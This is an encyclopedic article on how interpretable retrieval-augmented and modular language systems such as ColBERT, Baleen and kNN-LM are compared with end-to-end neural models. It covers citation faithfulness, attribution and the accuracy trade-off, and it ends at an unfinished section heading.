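# Interpretability of retrieval-based and modular language systems compared with end-to-end neural networks

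## What counts as an explanation of a language system's answer

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system arrived at its output. Early artificial intelligence programs were easier to understand because they mostly drew logical inferences over symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps. They were also expensive to build and failed on messy real cases, as described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Machine learning replaced them, and language systems now use neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the arithmetic turns input text into useful output text. Nobody can read a fact or a reason directly from the weights.

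Some language systems keep part of their work in readable form. They search a collection of documents before answering, or they split the job among separate parts that pass text to one another. Whether such systems are easier to understand than one large network depends on how they are built and what the person asking wants to know.

### Three ways to answer one question

Take the question "What is the capital of Germany?"

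An end-to-end model is a single neural network, trained as a whole to turn input text, such as a question, into output text, such as the answer "Berlin." *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) studied models of up to about 11 billion weights that were trained to answer questions with no text to consult, a task the paper named closed-book question answering. Such a model can draw only on parametric memory, which is the information that training stored in its weights. A person can read the question and the answer, and can also inspect the numbers in between, but those numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

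Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. That text is readable, but it is also model output, so its connection to the computation needs testing. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes from earlier experiments that models rely heavily on their written steps in some tasks, while in others they produce the steps after the answer is already determined.

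The second design adds a retriever, which searches a text collection for passages relevant to the question. A reader, usually a language model, then uses those passages to produce the answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used about the simplest version possible, in which an off-the-shelf search system found relevant text in Wikipedia and the researchers joined it to the question before giving both to the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave the general method its name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and listed among its attractions that people can inspect the knowledge the system consults. If the retriever returns a page from 1985 that names Bonn, a maintainer can also see the page and replace it with a newer one without retraining anything. But the reader is still a neural network with its own parametric memory, which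 almost certainly includes "Berlin".

A modular system divides the work further. One module might turn the question into a request (country: Germany; wanted: capital), another might look up the value, and a third might write the sentence. People can read what each module passes to the next, which can reveal mistakes that don't show in the final answer. If the first module wrote "wanted: largest city", the system would still correctly answer "Berlin", and only someone who read the request would notice the mistake. The process inside each module may not be readable, since a module can itself be a neural network, and its name is only a label that a designer chose.

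| Design | What a person can read | What stays unread |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end model | Question, answer, any written-out reasoning | Where "Berlin" came from and how |
| Retriever and reader | Also the search query and the retrieved passages | What the reader did with the passages; with a neural retriever, why it ranked them as it did |
| Chain of modules | The input and output of every module | How each module got from one to the other |

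### Four questions under one word

Someone who asks such a system "why Berlin?" may want any of four things, and the word "interpretable" runs them together:

- which source supports the answer;
- which source caused the answer;
- how the computation went;
- which training data shaped the model that gave it.

Two research communities had been working on parts of this list under the same name, "attribution", until *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguished the two meanings. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports an output, while contributive attribution finds a training source that strongly influenced the model to produce it. Both fit one definition. Given a piece of output $z$ that needs a source, a collection $D$ to search, and an evaluator $v$ that scores how well each source in $D$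 fits $z$, an attribution for $z$ is any source whose score reaches a chosen cutoff.

The meaning depends almost entirely on the choice of evaluator $v$ and document collection $D$. If the answer $z$ is "Berlin", an evaluator that checks for an exact match accepts every document containing that word, including one about the city's nightclubs. An evaluator that checks whether the document implies the full claim accepts far fewer. Neither uses information about how the model worked, so each would accept the same documents if a person had typed the answer. Worledge and colleagues argue that checking a fact against an outside collection does little to explain why the model produced it, and gives little help in correcting the model when the fact is wrong.

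Contributive methods have the opposite weakness. They score each training example by its importance to the output, and a text with no visible relation to the question can score high. For a question about the capital of Germany, a document that mentions neither Germany nor capitals might have changed the model's weights in a way that helped produce the answer. Even if accurate, such a score is of limited use to someone checking a fact.

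A person can know that a retrieved passage caused a system's answer without knowing how the system used the passage. The reader model may have copied the word that follows "the capital of Germany is", or the passage may only have triggered recall of an answer stored in the model's weights. To predict what the system will do with a false passage, a person needs to know which of these happened.

Retrieval makes it much easier to check whether an answer is supported, because the passage is there to read. How much it helps identify what caused the answer depends on how much information the reader model already has in its weights. *NanoKnow* (2026) measured this on nanochat, a family of small models whose training data is known. Larger models answered more questions correctly without a passage. Every model improved sharply when given a passage containing the answer, but the relative gain was smaller,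 on average, for the larger ones. A larger reader model can therefore more often produce the same answer from either its weights or the passage, and it may not have used the passage.

One remedy is to keep the model from answering from facts stored in its weights. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymized text so that they would learn language without learning facts. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a model with three billion weights scored 40.3 percent after ordinary training and 3.8 percent after training on anonymized text. If such a model answers correctly when given a passage, the passage is very likely the reason. If it is given five passages, one still has to find out which of them led to the answer.

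### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones is dangerous. Researchers had used both terms for some years, often without distinguishing them. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. It can have either property without the other. For example, a network that learns from human-written explanations how to justify another network's decisions will probably produce reasonable-sounding explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to how the other network made those decisions.

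A judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning, this may be the worst outcome, worse than having no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right, or whether it helps them, does not test its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes the model's reasoning. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. To show that helpfulness is also a poor test, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a made-up system that highlights words in its input as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users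 soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight is false as an account of the model.

The remaining approach is to test explanations by experiment. If an explanation marks certain words as important, an experimenter can erase them and see whether the output changes, or erase everything else and see whether it stays the same. This method, called ablation, is also flawed because it treats the contributions of different words as independent, which they often are not. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass every such test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will differ from it somewhere. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs, than keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful.

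### When a citation is faithful

In a retrieval system the explanation that users actually see is usually a citation. Wallat and colleagues carry the idea of faithfulness over to it. Let $s$ be a statement in the answer and $A$ the set of documents that the system retrieved. Citing document $a$ for $s$ is faithful if

1. $a$ is in $A$;
2. $a$ supports $s$;
3. $a$ causally affected $s$.

Citation correctness, the middle condition, is necessary for citation faithfulness but does not guarantee it. Most evaluations of cited answers had not tested for anything beyond correctness.

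Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system that is asked for the capital of Germany and retrieves two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best night-life. The system answers "Berlin" and could have arrived at its citation in three ways. It may have taken the answer from document 1 and cited that document, which is faithful. It may have produced the answer from parametric memory, then cited document 1 because it agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and the citation is correct but unfaithful. Or it may have answered from memory and cited document 2 because the word "Berlin" occurs there, which is both wrong and unfaithful.

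A careful reader can catch the citation of document 2 by opening the document. But they can't distinguish the faithful citation of document 1 from the post-rationalized one, because the two look identical on the screen. Although this does no harm for this question, the distinction matters in law or medicine, where documents are long and a passage can appear to support an answer that came from something the model learned in training, which may be out of date.

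Some systems cannot meet the causal condition. In one common arrangement, the model writes its answer first, and a separate search then finds documents to attach. In another, the model receives retrieved documents before it writes, but the citations come from a second, independent search. Wallat and colleagues class both as unfaithful by design. A model that writes its citations along with its answer can be faithful, but their experiments on Cohere's Command R+, a model of this type, found signs of frequent post-rationalization.

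Wallat and colleagues propose two checks for the causal condition. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Altering the relevant information in the cited document should change either the answer or the way the model arrives at it. Suppose an experimenter edits document 1 to read "Bonn". If the system now answers "Bonn", it was relying on the document. If it still answers "Berlin", it may have ignored the document from the start, or it may have used it before and fallen back on memory once the text looked wrong. On its own, an unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the system ignored the document. The experimenter also has to check whether the citation disappears and, ideally, what happens inside the model.

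### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Many users would choose unreadable designs if readable ones gave worse answers. The best-known depiction of this trade-off comes from the DARPA programme whose call for proposals opened this section. The call asserts an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability: the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees (flowcharts of simple tests), are less accurate. Gunning's slides for prospective applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), include a chart that plots about a dozen families of methods by prediction accuracy and explainability. The chart is labelled "notional", and Gunning and Aha used the same word for the version they printed in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019).

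In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticized the chart because it was not based on data and its axes have no units. She also asked whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. The complaint about missing data is weaker than it sounds, because DARPA had labelled the chart a sketch. But Rudin's main argument is against the sentence about inherent tension, which DARPA did not label that way.

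The first half of the argument is that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin and collaborators used an algorithm to find a list of three if-then rules based only on age, sex and prior offences, and the rules had similar error rates to COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Because researchers could read the models, they found errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions significantly. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest that asked for a black box plus an explanation, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes.

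Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. Many different models can usually fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

The other half of Rudin's argument concerns explanations added to a black box afterwards. Rudin argues that they must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. Worse, an explanation can reproduce the model's predictions while using different inputs. A rule that uses race can imitate quite well a model that uses only age and criminal history, since the three are correlated in the data, but it would wrongly attribute the model's decisions to race. A post-rationalized citation fails in much the same way, because it fits the answer but misrepresents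 how the system produced it. This half of the argument rests more on logic than on any particular dataset, and it applies to language with little adjustment.

But Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any explanation added later. Attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each word of its input, were treated as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they were faithful. A chain of modules needs the same testing, even if the modules have sensible names.

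The accuracy half of Rudin's argument is harder to apply to language. Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables of criminal, credit, medical and inspection records, in which each column (age, number of prior arrests) means something by itself. The New York project included free text from repair tickets, but its most accurate models were sparse ones built on meaningful features, and they predicted failures rather than generating text. Rudin's one example from outside this kind of data is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of stored examples. It is about as accurate as the networks it was based on.

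An appendix to Rudin's 2018 paper names images and speech as fields where the choice of algorithm does affect performance. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) group text with images and sound as "raw" data, in which a single word or pixel is not useful on its own. They grant that neural networks currently have the advantage on such data, but maintain that interpretable neural networks can match other neural networks even there. The studies they cite for this are from computer vision.

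*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) describes how older systems turned a document into a table-like list of readable features, such as word counts and parts of speech, while newer ones convert it early on into a long vector of numbers whose individual dimensions people can no longer easily understand. Performance improved with the change. A three-rule list works when the inputs are age and prior arrests and the output is yes or no, but no one has a comparable list for writing a paragraph about Germany. According to the Rashomon set argument, a simple model probably exists where many good ones do, but the argument provides no way to find that model or to determine whether language is such a case.

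Later evidence has done little to settle the general dispute over whether interpretability reduces accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks, in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones by a limited margin, and a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still describes a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Views within DARPA shifted somewhat. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide deck by Turek, the programme's last manager, shows the old chart, still marked notional, but also has a slide headed "XAI can improve ML performance". Little of this evidence concerns systems that write text. More direct evidence would have to come from language models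 with interpretability built in, such as the one in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025).

There is already some evidence on retrieval in language systems, and it does not fit the DARPA chart well. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, adding retrieved text significantly improved the accuracy of the smaller models. The original RAG system gave more factual and more specific responses than BART, a comparable model without retrieval. In both cases, the researchers added a part that people can read and the answers improved, but the model that used the retrieved text remained as opaque as before.

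## ColBERT-QA and Baleen: answers that come with their source passages

In a 2021 post on Stanford University's AI blog, the computer scientists Omar Khattab, Christopher Potts and Matei Zaharia argued for retrieval over large end-to-end models, chiefly T5 and GPT-3. In their view, such models were inefficient, because only a few organizations could afford to train them; opaque, because nobody could tell which sources, if any, an answer came from; and static, because a model trained on Wikipedia as it stood in 2019 could not be updated to the 2021 version without expensive retraining.

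Retrieval was meant to help with these problems. If the facts sit in a text collection, the model's weights only have to deal with language, so the model can be much smaller and a maintainer can update the facts by editing text. The post also offered a "transparent contract with users" to address opacity, in which people can read the passages retrieved for each answer and judge for themselves whether they are relevant and credible. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, by the researchers behind T5, had already acknowledged that systems with a text collection offer "a useful form of interpretability", whereas T5 spreads its knowledge over its weights "in an inexplicable way".

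ColBERT-QA and Baleen, both from Stanford, let a reader inspect part of how they pick passages out of millions and part of how they get from those passages to an answer. Reading the passages alone does not explain either step.

### How ColBERT ranks passages

ColBERT-QA and Baleen use the retriever ColBERT, which builds on Google's language model BERT. Search engineers already had two main ways of using BERT, but neither produced a score that a person could break down into parts.

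In single-vector retrieval, BERT turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and does the same for the question. The score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The system can compute the passage vectors in advance, which makes the search fast, but a single vector has to represent everything in a passage. In joint re-ranking, BERT reads the question and a passage together, so every word can affect how it interprets every other. This is more accurate but far slower, because BERT has to run again for each pair. In practice, it can only re-sort a short list found by a simpler search.

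Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, proposed a compromise that they called late interaction. It works as follows:

1. Before any question arrives, BERT reads each passage and produces one vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Each vector also reflects the words around the token. The system stores them all.
2. When a question arrives, BERT produces one vector for each of its tokens, without seeing any passage.
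3. For each question token, the system finds the most similar token in the passage and keeps that similarity.
4. It adds up the similarities it kept.

For a query $q$ and a document $d$, the score is

$$S(q,d) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \; E_{q_i} \cdot E_{d_j}$$

where $E_{q_i}$ is the vector of the $i$-th query token and $E_{d_j}$ that of the $j$-th document token. All vectors have length one, so each product lies between −1 and 1. The last two steps contain nothing learned. All the training goes into the BERT encoder that makes the vectors.

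Suppose the query is "capital Germany" and a very short document reads "Berlin, German capital". With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

| Query token | "Berlin" | "German" | "capital" | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Germany" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The score is 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85. A second document, "Berlin night life", might get 0.50 for "capital" and 0.60 for "Germany", both from its token "Berlin", for a total of 1.10. An inspector can see that the first document ranked higher because it had a close match for each query word, while the second document's whole score came from "Berlin". A single-vector system would have produced only the two totals.

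The inspector can also see that the score keeps only the best match for each query token and so, as *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) points out, ignores how many other tokens in the document match well.

Using this readable score reduced accuracy only a little. Khattab and Zaharia tested ColBERT on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real queries from the Bing search engine. On a measure that rewards placing a relevant passage near the top of the list, ColBERT scored 34.9, compared with 36.0 for joint re-ranking with the same BERT model. ColBERT re-ranked a thousand passages in 61 milliseconds, while joint re-ranking took 10,700. In a separate test on smaller versions of the models, a single-vector design did considerably worse than late interaction. ColBERT's main drawback was storage, since its vectors for MS MARCO filled 286 gibibytes at full size.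 A compressed version needed only 27 and scored one point lower.

### Reading the matches

The token similarities add up to the score exactly, so they are a faithful account of the last step of the ranking. This also holds for recent models such as *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026), which starts from the same sum. The individual similarities are harder to interpret. The table above labels its rows and columns with words, but the system compares vectors, and a token's vector also carries information from the rest of the sentence.

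*A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) gives example match scores for the question "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Frankreich?" ("What is the capital of France?"). The query token "Hauptstadt" (capital) matches "Hauptstadt" in a document with a score of 0.9642. It also matches "die" (the), the word just before "Hauptstadt" in the document, with a score of 0.9090. The word "die" has nothing to do with capitals by itself, but its vector here apparently includes the meaning of the noun that follows.

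*A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2020) found a similar pattern across 400 test queries, using a slightly simplified ColBERT. In the query "the symptoms of shingles", the token "of" mostly matched the word "shingles" in the passages. In "when did family feud come out ?", about a television show, "come" matched words from outside the query 97 percent of the time, including "released", "july" and "landing". Rare words were matched more literally. For a query about left ventricular hypertrophy, the model relied heavily on exact matches for "ventricular" and "hypertrophy". Someone inspecting the matches can therefore interpret those on rare words more or less literally, but has to be careful with those on common words.

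Formal and colleagues also ran an ablation in which they removed one word's similarities from the sum and measured how closely the new ranking agreed with the old one, where 1 means no change. Removing "shingles", the name of the disease, gave an agreement of 0.88, only slightly lower than the 0.93 for removing "of". Because "of" was also matching "shingles", removing the word itself probably left some of its influence in place. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about ablation, that words do not contribute independently, applies even to a score that is a plain sum.

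Some terms of the sum do not correspond to any word in the query. ColBERT pads every query to 32 tokens with blank placeholders, and BERT gives each placeholder a vector based on the rest of the query. Khattab and Zaharia found that this padding noticeably improves the ranking. But for a two-word query, most of the 32 similarities belong to placeholders, which the worked example left out. *Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer* (2022) describes the transparency of the token-by-token table as an advantage but notes that it is hard to explain reliably to users what each placeholder stands for.

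The breakdown shows where two scores differ, but Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, writes that its terms "do not identify which input word caused them". Kong used a modified version of ColBERT's successor to compare professional profiles that differed only in a first name. For the query "Who is an experienced doctor?", Neha's profile scored 2.47 and Jasmine's 2.72. Neha's similarity was 0.011 higher for "doctor" and 0.030 lower for "who", so most of the gap came from other positions. Over 55,440 such swaps, positions outside the question's own words, such as special markers, accounted for 46 percent of the total change. Only the name changed, so it must have caused all of these differences, but the breakdown spreads them over "who", "doctor" and the markers.

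People also don't find the matches especially convincing. In *FGR-ColBERT*, Jarolím and Fajčík (2026) asked annotators to mark the relevant words in 140 passages and compared the marks with ColBERT's token scores. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, plain ColBERT scored 51.7. A version trained to highlight relevant words scored 64.5, about the same as a language model 245 times its size. But that version computes its highlights from a second set of vectors and still ranks passages with the first, so the highlights people prefer are less directly connected to the scores that determine the ranking.

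### From passage to answer

Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2020), in *Relevance-guided Supervision for OpenQA with ColBERT*, added a reader to the retriever and called the result ColBERT-QA. The reader is a second BERT model that takes the question and one retrieved passage at a time, and scores every short stretch of text in the passage as a possible answer. The answer is therefore always copied from a passage the system can identify. A reader that generates text freely, like the one in the original RAG system, can produce words that appear in none of its passages, and researchers later built tools such as ContextCite to find out what such a reader's answers depend on.

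A reader model that copies its answer from a passage cannot post-rationalize in the usual way, by writing "Berlin" from memory and then looking for a passage that agrees. But the passage may not support the answer. If the reader copies "Berlin" from a text about the city's night life, that text is the source of the word but not evidence that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The reader's parametric memory may also influence which words it selects.

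The training method does little to rule this out. Some question sets, such as TriviaQA, come with short answers but no passages that people have marked as evidence, so Khattab and colleagues counted a passage as a good example if the current retriever ranked it highly and it contained the answer string. They knew that the string often turns up in irrelevant passages, and they relied on the ranking to filter most of those out. They then trained a better retriever on the examples and repeated the process.

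Separating the retriever from the reader helps locate mistakes. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer string for 85.3 percent of test questions. The complete system gave exactly the expected answer for 47.8 percent, so many of its failures must have occurred after the retriever had found the answer string. Better retrieval did not always help. After the third round of training, the retriever found the answer string slightly more often than after the second (85.3 percent against 85.0), but the reader trained with it scored slightly lower on the validation questions (47.9 against 48.6). Khattab and colleagues suspect that a stronger retriever also finds more passages that look right but are wrong, and that these lead the reader to wrong answers. Testing this would require examining the reader's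 internal workings, which the passages don't reveal.

### Searching in several hops

Checking some claims takes more than one passage. *Baleen* (Khattab, Potts and Zaharia, 2021) gives the example of a claim that the most valuable player in a game Red Flaherty umpired later entered the Baseball Hall of Fame. No single Wikipedia page is enough to check this claim, and it does not name the player whose page matters most.

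Baleen searches in rounds, or hops. After each hop a component called the condenser reads the retrieved passages, scores their sentences and keeps only the few it rates as relevant. The system adds those sentences to the query for the next hop. For the baseball claim the query grows like this:

1. The first hop adds that Red Flaherty umpired in the World Series of 1955, 1958, 1965 and 1970.
2. The next adds that people remember the 1965 World Series for its MVP, Sandy Koufax.
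3. The last adds that Koufax was elected to the Baseball Hall of Fame.

A reader model then decides whether the corpus supports the claim. Its only input is the claim and the condensed sentences, so a person can read everything it was given, usually in less than a minute. They could also see which hop had gone wrong if, for example, the first had retrieved a sentence about Robert Flaherty or the second had retrieved one about the MVP of 1958. Khattab and colleagues wrote only that condensing "may provide stronger interpretability".

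The trail does not show why Baleen made each choice. After the first hop, the query mentions four World Series and the Hall of Fame, and the retriever has to pick out the 1965 Series. To do so, Baleen modifies ColBERT's score to count only the query tokens that best match each passage. A person can list those tokens, but the reason they matched best lies in the encoder, which is a neural network. The condenser is also a neural network, so a person can read the sentences it kept but can't tell why it kept them.

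Khattab and colleagues tested Baleen on HoVer, a collection of about 26,000 claims that need evidence from two to four Wikipedia pages. The Stanford post reports that Baleen found all the required passages in 92 percent of examples, against 45 percent for the official baseline, which searched once by matching words. According to the Baleen paper, these figures cover only claims that Wikipedia supports, and an example counts as a success if all the required passages are among the top 100 retrieved.

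The condensed trail is much less complete than that. On the validation claims, Baleen selected exactly the right set of sentences 39 percent of the time, though people did so only 56 percent of the time. The HoVer score is more forgiving, requiring a correct verdict and at least one supporting sentence from every page needed. On the test set, Baleen scored 57.5 percent, compared with 15.3 for the baseline. Its verdicts were right 84.9 percent of the time, so for roughly 27 percent of the claims it reached the right verdict without finding a supporting sentence from every page needed.

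A system can reach the right verdict without using the evidence in at least two ways. In *HoVer*, Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) tested a model that was given only the claims, and it got 63.7 percent of the verdicts right, where guessing would give 50. The wording of the claims evidently contained clues to the verdict. HoVer also uses a single label, "not supported", both for claims that Wikipedia contradicts and for claims it does not settle, so a system that fails to find a page may return that label and be right by luck. Someone who reads Baleen's trail can check whether the sentences justify the verdict, but cannot tell from the trail alone whether the model needed them to reach it.

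Condensing did not make retrieval worse. Baleen found all the evidence for 92.2 percent of the supported claims when it passed on selected sentences after each hop, and for 91.2 percent when it passed on a whole top-ranked passage instead. Combining the two methods raised this to 94.5 percent, about two points higher than the condensed version, which was the most readable. The condensed version also needed training data in which people had marked the relevant sentences, which is more expensive to collect than a list of relevant passages.

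### The comparison with T5 and GPT-3

The post reports that ColBERT-QA gave exactly the expected answer to 47.8 percent of the questions in Natural Questions. T5-11B, which has about 24 times as many weights as ColBERT-QA, did so for 34.8 percent, and GPT-3, which has about 400 times as many as ColBERT-QA, for 29.9 percent.

These systems did slightly different tasks. ColBERT-QA and T5 both trained on thousands of questions from the dataset, while GPT-3 saw only a few examples in its input, a condition that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes as stricter than earlier tests without a text collection. Exact-match scoring also favors systems that copy from Wikipedia over those that write their own answers. When the T5 researchers checked by hand 150 answers that had been marked wrong, they found that only 62 percent were actually wrong. In one case, the expected answer was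 "Florida" and T5 had named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center. After they corrected for such errors and dropped questions that nobody could answer without more context, T5's score rose to 57.8. That score can't be compared with ColBERT-QA's 47.8, which would also rise with the same adjustments, though probably by less. ColBERT-QA may well have been the better system, but the 13-point gap overstates its advantage.

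A system with ordinary keyword search and a small BERT reader scored 32.6 percent, below T5. Replacing the keyword search with ColBERT and keeping the reader the same size raised the score to 42.3, and a larger reader raised it to 47.8. Most of the advantage over T5 thus came from better search, which is also the part of the system whose score people can break down. The result is fair evidence that in 2021 a system could show its sources and still be more accurate than much larger models that could not. That size comparison counts only weights and leaves out the stored vectors, which take up a lot of space. Later work such as RETRO and MassiveDS bears more directly on current models.

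### Editing the corpus

The transparent contract also implies that a maintainer can delete or correct a bad passage that leads to a wrong answer. Khattab, Potts and Zaharia make this point in the Stanford post, but add that making models faithful to such edits was still "an active area of work".

Deletion is fairly safe when the reader copies its answers from passages, because the system cannot answer "Bonn" once no passage in the collection contains that word. Correction is less certain, because the retriever has to find the new passage and the reader has to choose the right words from it, and both were trained on older text. *SituatedQA* (2021) tested this by giving question-answering systems a newer Wikipedia than the one they had trained with. The systems updated some of their answers, but large gains came only after further training on newer questions and answers. The paper concluded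 that changing the text alone is "not sufficient to keep models up-to-date".

*Atlas* (2022) describes an 11-billion-parameter retrieval system tested on questions whose answers change over time. The researchers trained one version on 2020 answers, then gave it a 2017 Wikipedia index. It scored 50.1 percent against the 2017 answers and 4.2 percent against the 2020 answers, so it mostly followed the text it was given rather than the answers it was trained on.

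## kNN-LM: predictions computed from stored examples

ColBERT-QA, Baleen and Atlas pass retrieved text to an unreadable neural network. For part of each prediction, the nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM) instead converts stored examples into probabilities with a formula that a person can check by hand. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) added this mechanism to an existing language model without changing its weights.

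### From distances to probabilities

A language model writes text by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then choosing one. kNN-LM computes those probabilities in four steps:

1. Before anyone uses the system, the trained model reads a text collection once. At each position it computes a vector for the context (the words so far), and the system saves this vector with the word that came next. WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words, produces 103 million entries.
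2. To predict a word, the model computes a vector for the current context, and the system finds the $k$ saved vectors closest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024.
3. The system turns each distance $d$ into a weight, $e^{-d}$, so that closer neighbours count for more, and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Each neighbour's weight goes to the word saved with it.
4. The system mixes these probabilities with the ones the model would have given by itself.

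For a context $x$ and a possible next word $y$, where $v_i$ is the word saved with neighbour $i$, the formulas are

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, v_i = y} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j}}$$

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda \, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the weight given to the stored examples. A value of 0.25 worked best when the datastore held the model's own training text.

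Suppose the context is "The capital of Germany is" and the system retrieves only three neighbours. With invented distances and $\lambda = 0.25$, the calculation looks like this:

| Stored context | Next word | Distance | Weight | Share of $p_{\text{kNN}}$ | Contribution to $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is" | Berlin | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.665 | 0.166 |
| "In 1985 the capital of West Germany was" | Bonn | 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 0.061 |
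| "The German parliament sits in" | Berlin | 3.0 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.023 |

If the neural network alone gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.60, the final probability is 0.166 + 0.023 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.639. The first stored sentence contributes 0.166 of this, the sentence about parliament 0.023, and the neural network the remaining 0.450.

### What the shares explain

The table above shows how much each stored sentence added to the probability of the answer, whereas a citation shows only that a passage is related to the answer. These shares don't have to be estimated, because the system computed the prediction by adding them up. They also can't be post-rationalizations, because each stored sentence enters the sum before the system chooses a word. In *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2021) apply the same method to translation and call such models interpretable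 because people can directly inspect the data behind a prediction. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a kNN-LM datastore to trace a language model's output back to its context.

A prediction from the original paper shows how an inspector can trace probability to stored examples. The text describes a singer's first operatic performance, "as Micaela in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The model alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167, and the neighbours gave it 0.624. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the mixture comes to 0.281. About a third of that 0.281 came from a single stored sentence about Mahler bringing five new operas to a theatre, "including Bizet's" *Carmen*.

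That sentence is evidence that Bizet wrote *Carmen*, but it doesn't mention Micaela, so it only partly supports the answer it helped produce. Other neighbours don't support the answer. For a sentence about how the mushroom *Mycena maculata* changes with age, the closest entry described a morel, a different mushroom, and contributed the word "develops". So a neighbour can have a large share without supporting the answer.

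The shares also don't show what would happen if a maintainer deleted an entry. Without the first sentence in the worked example, the weights of the other two would scale up to make up the difference. The probability of "Berlin" would fall from 0.639 to 0.517, a drop of 0.122, which is less than the 0.166 the deleted sentence had contributed. In a real system, another neighbour would also replace the deleted one. A maintainer can find the actual effect by rerunning the formula, which is far easier than retraining a network without one sentence.

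### What the shares leave out

When $\lambda$ is 0.25, the original network's output makes up three quarters of every prediction. If the datastore holds the network's own training text, each stored sentence also influenced the network's parameters during training, and the sentence's share of a prediction does not include that influence.

The table also doesn't explain why one context is closer than another, because the distances, like ColBERT's similarities, depend on vectors from a neural network. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, found that neighbours are often useful for reasons other than similar meaning. They gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Retrieval with the model's full vectors helped, but retrieval with vectors that carried mainly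 word meaning mostly did no better than no retrieval, and often did worse. For sentences with rare words, most of the benefit came from retrieved examples with the same grammatical structure.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the stored examples. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, recovered 55 percent of the improvement without retrieving anything, by combining predictions from two internal vectors of the same network. They also found that an approximate search, which sometimes misses the true nearest neighbours, worked better than an exact one. The shares remain correct for the neighbours the system used, but a large part of the improvement may have had little to do with what those sentences say.

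### Better perplexity, but not better text

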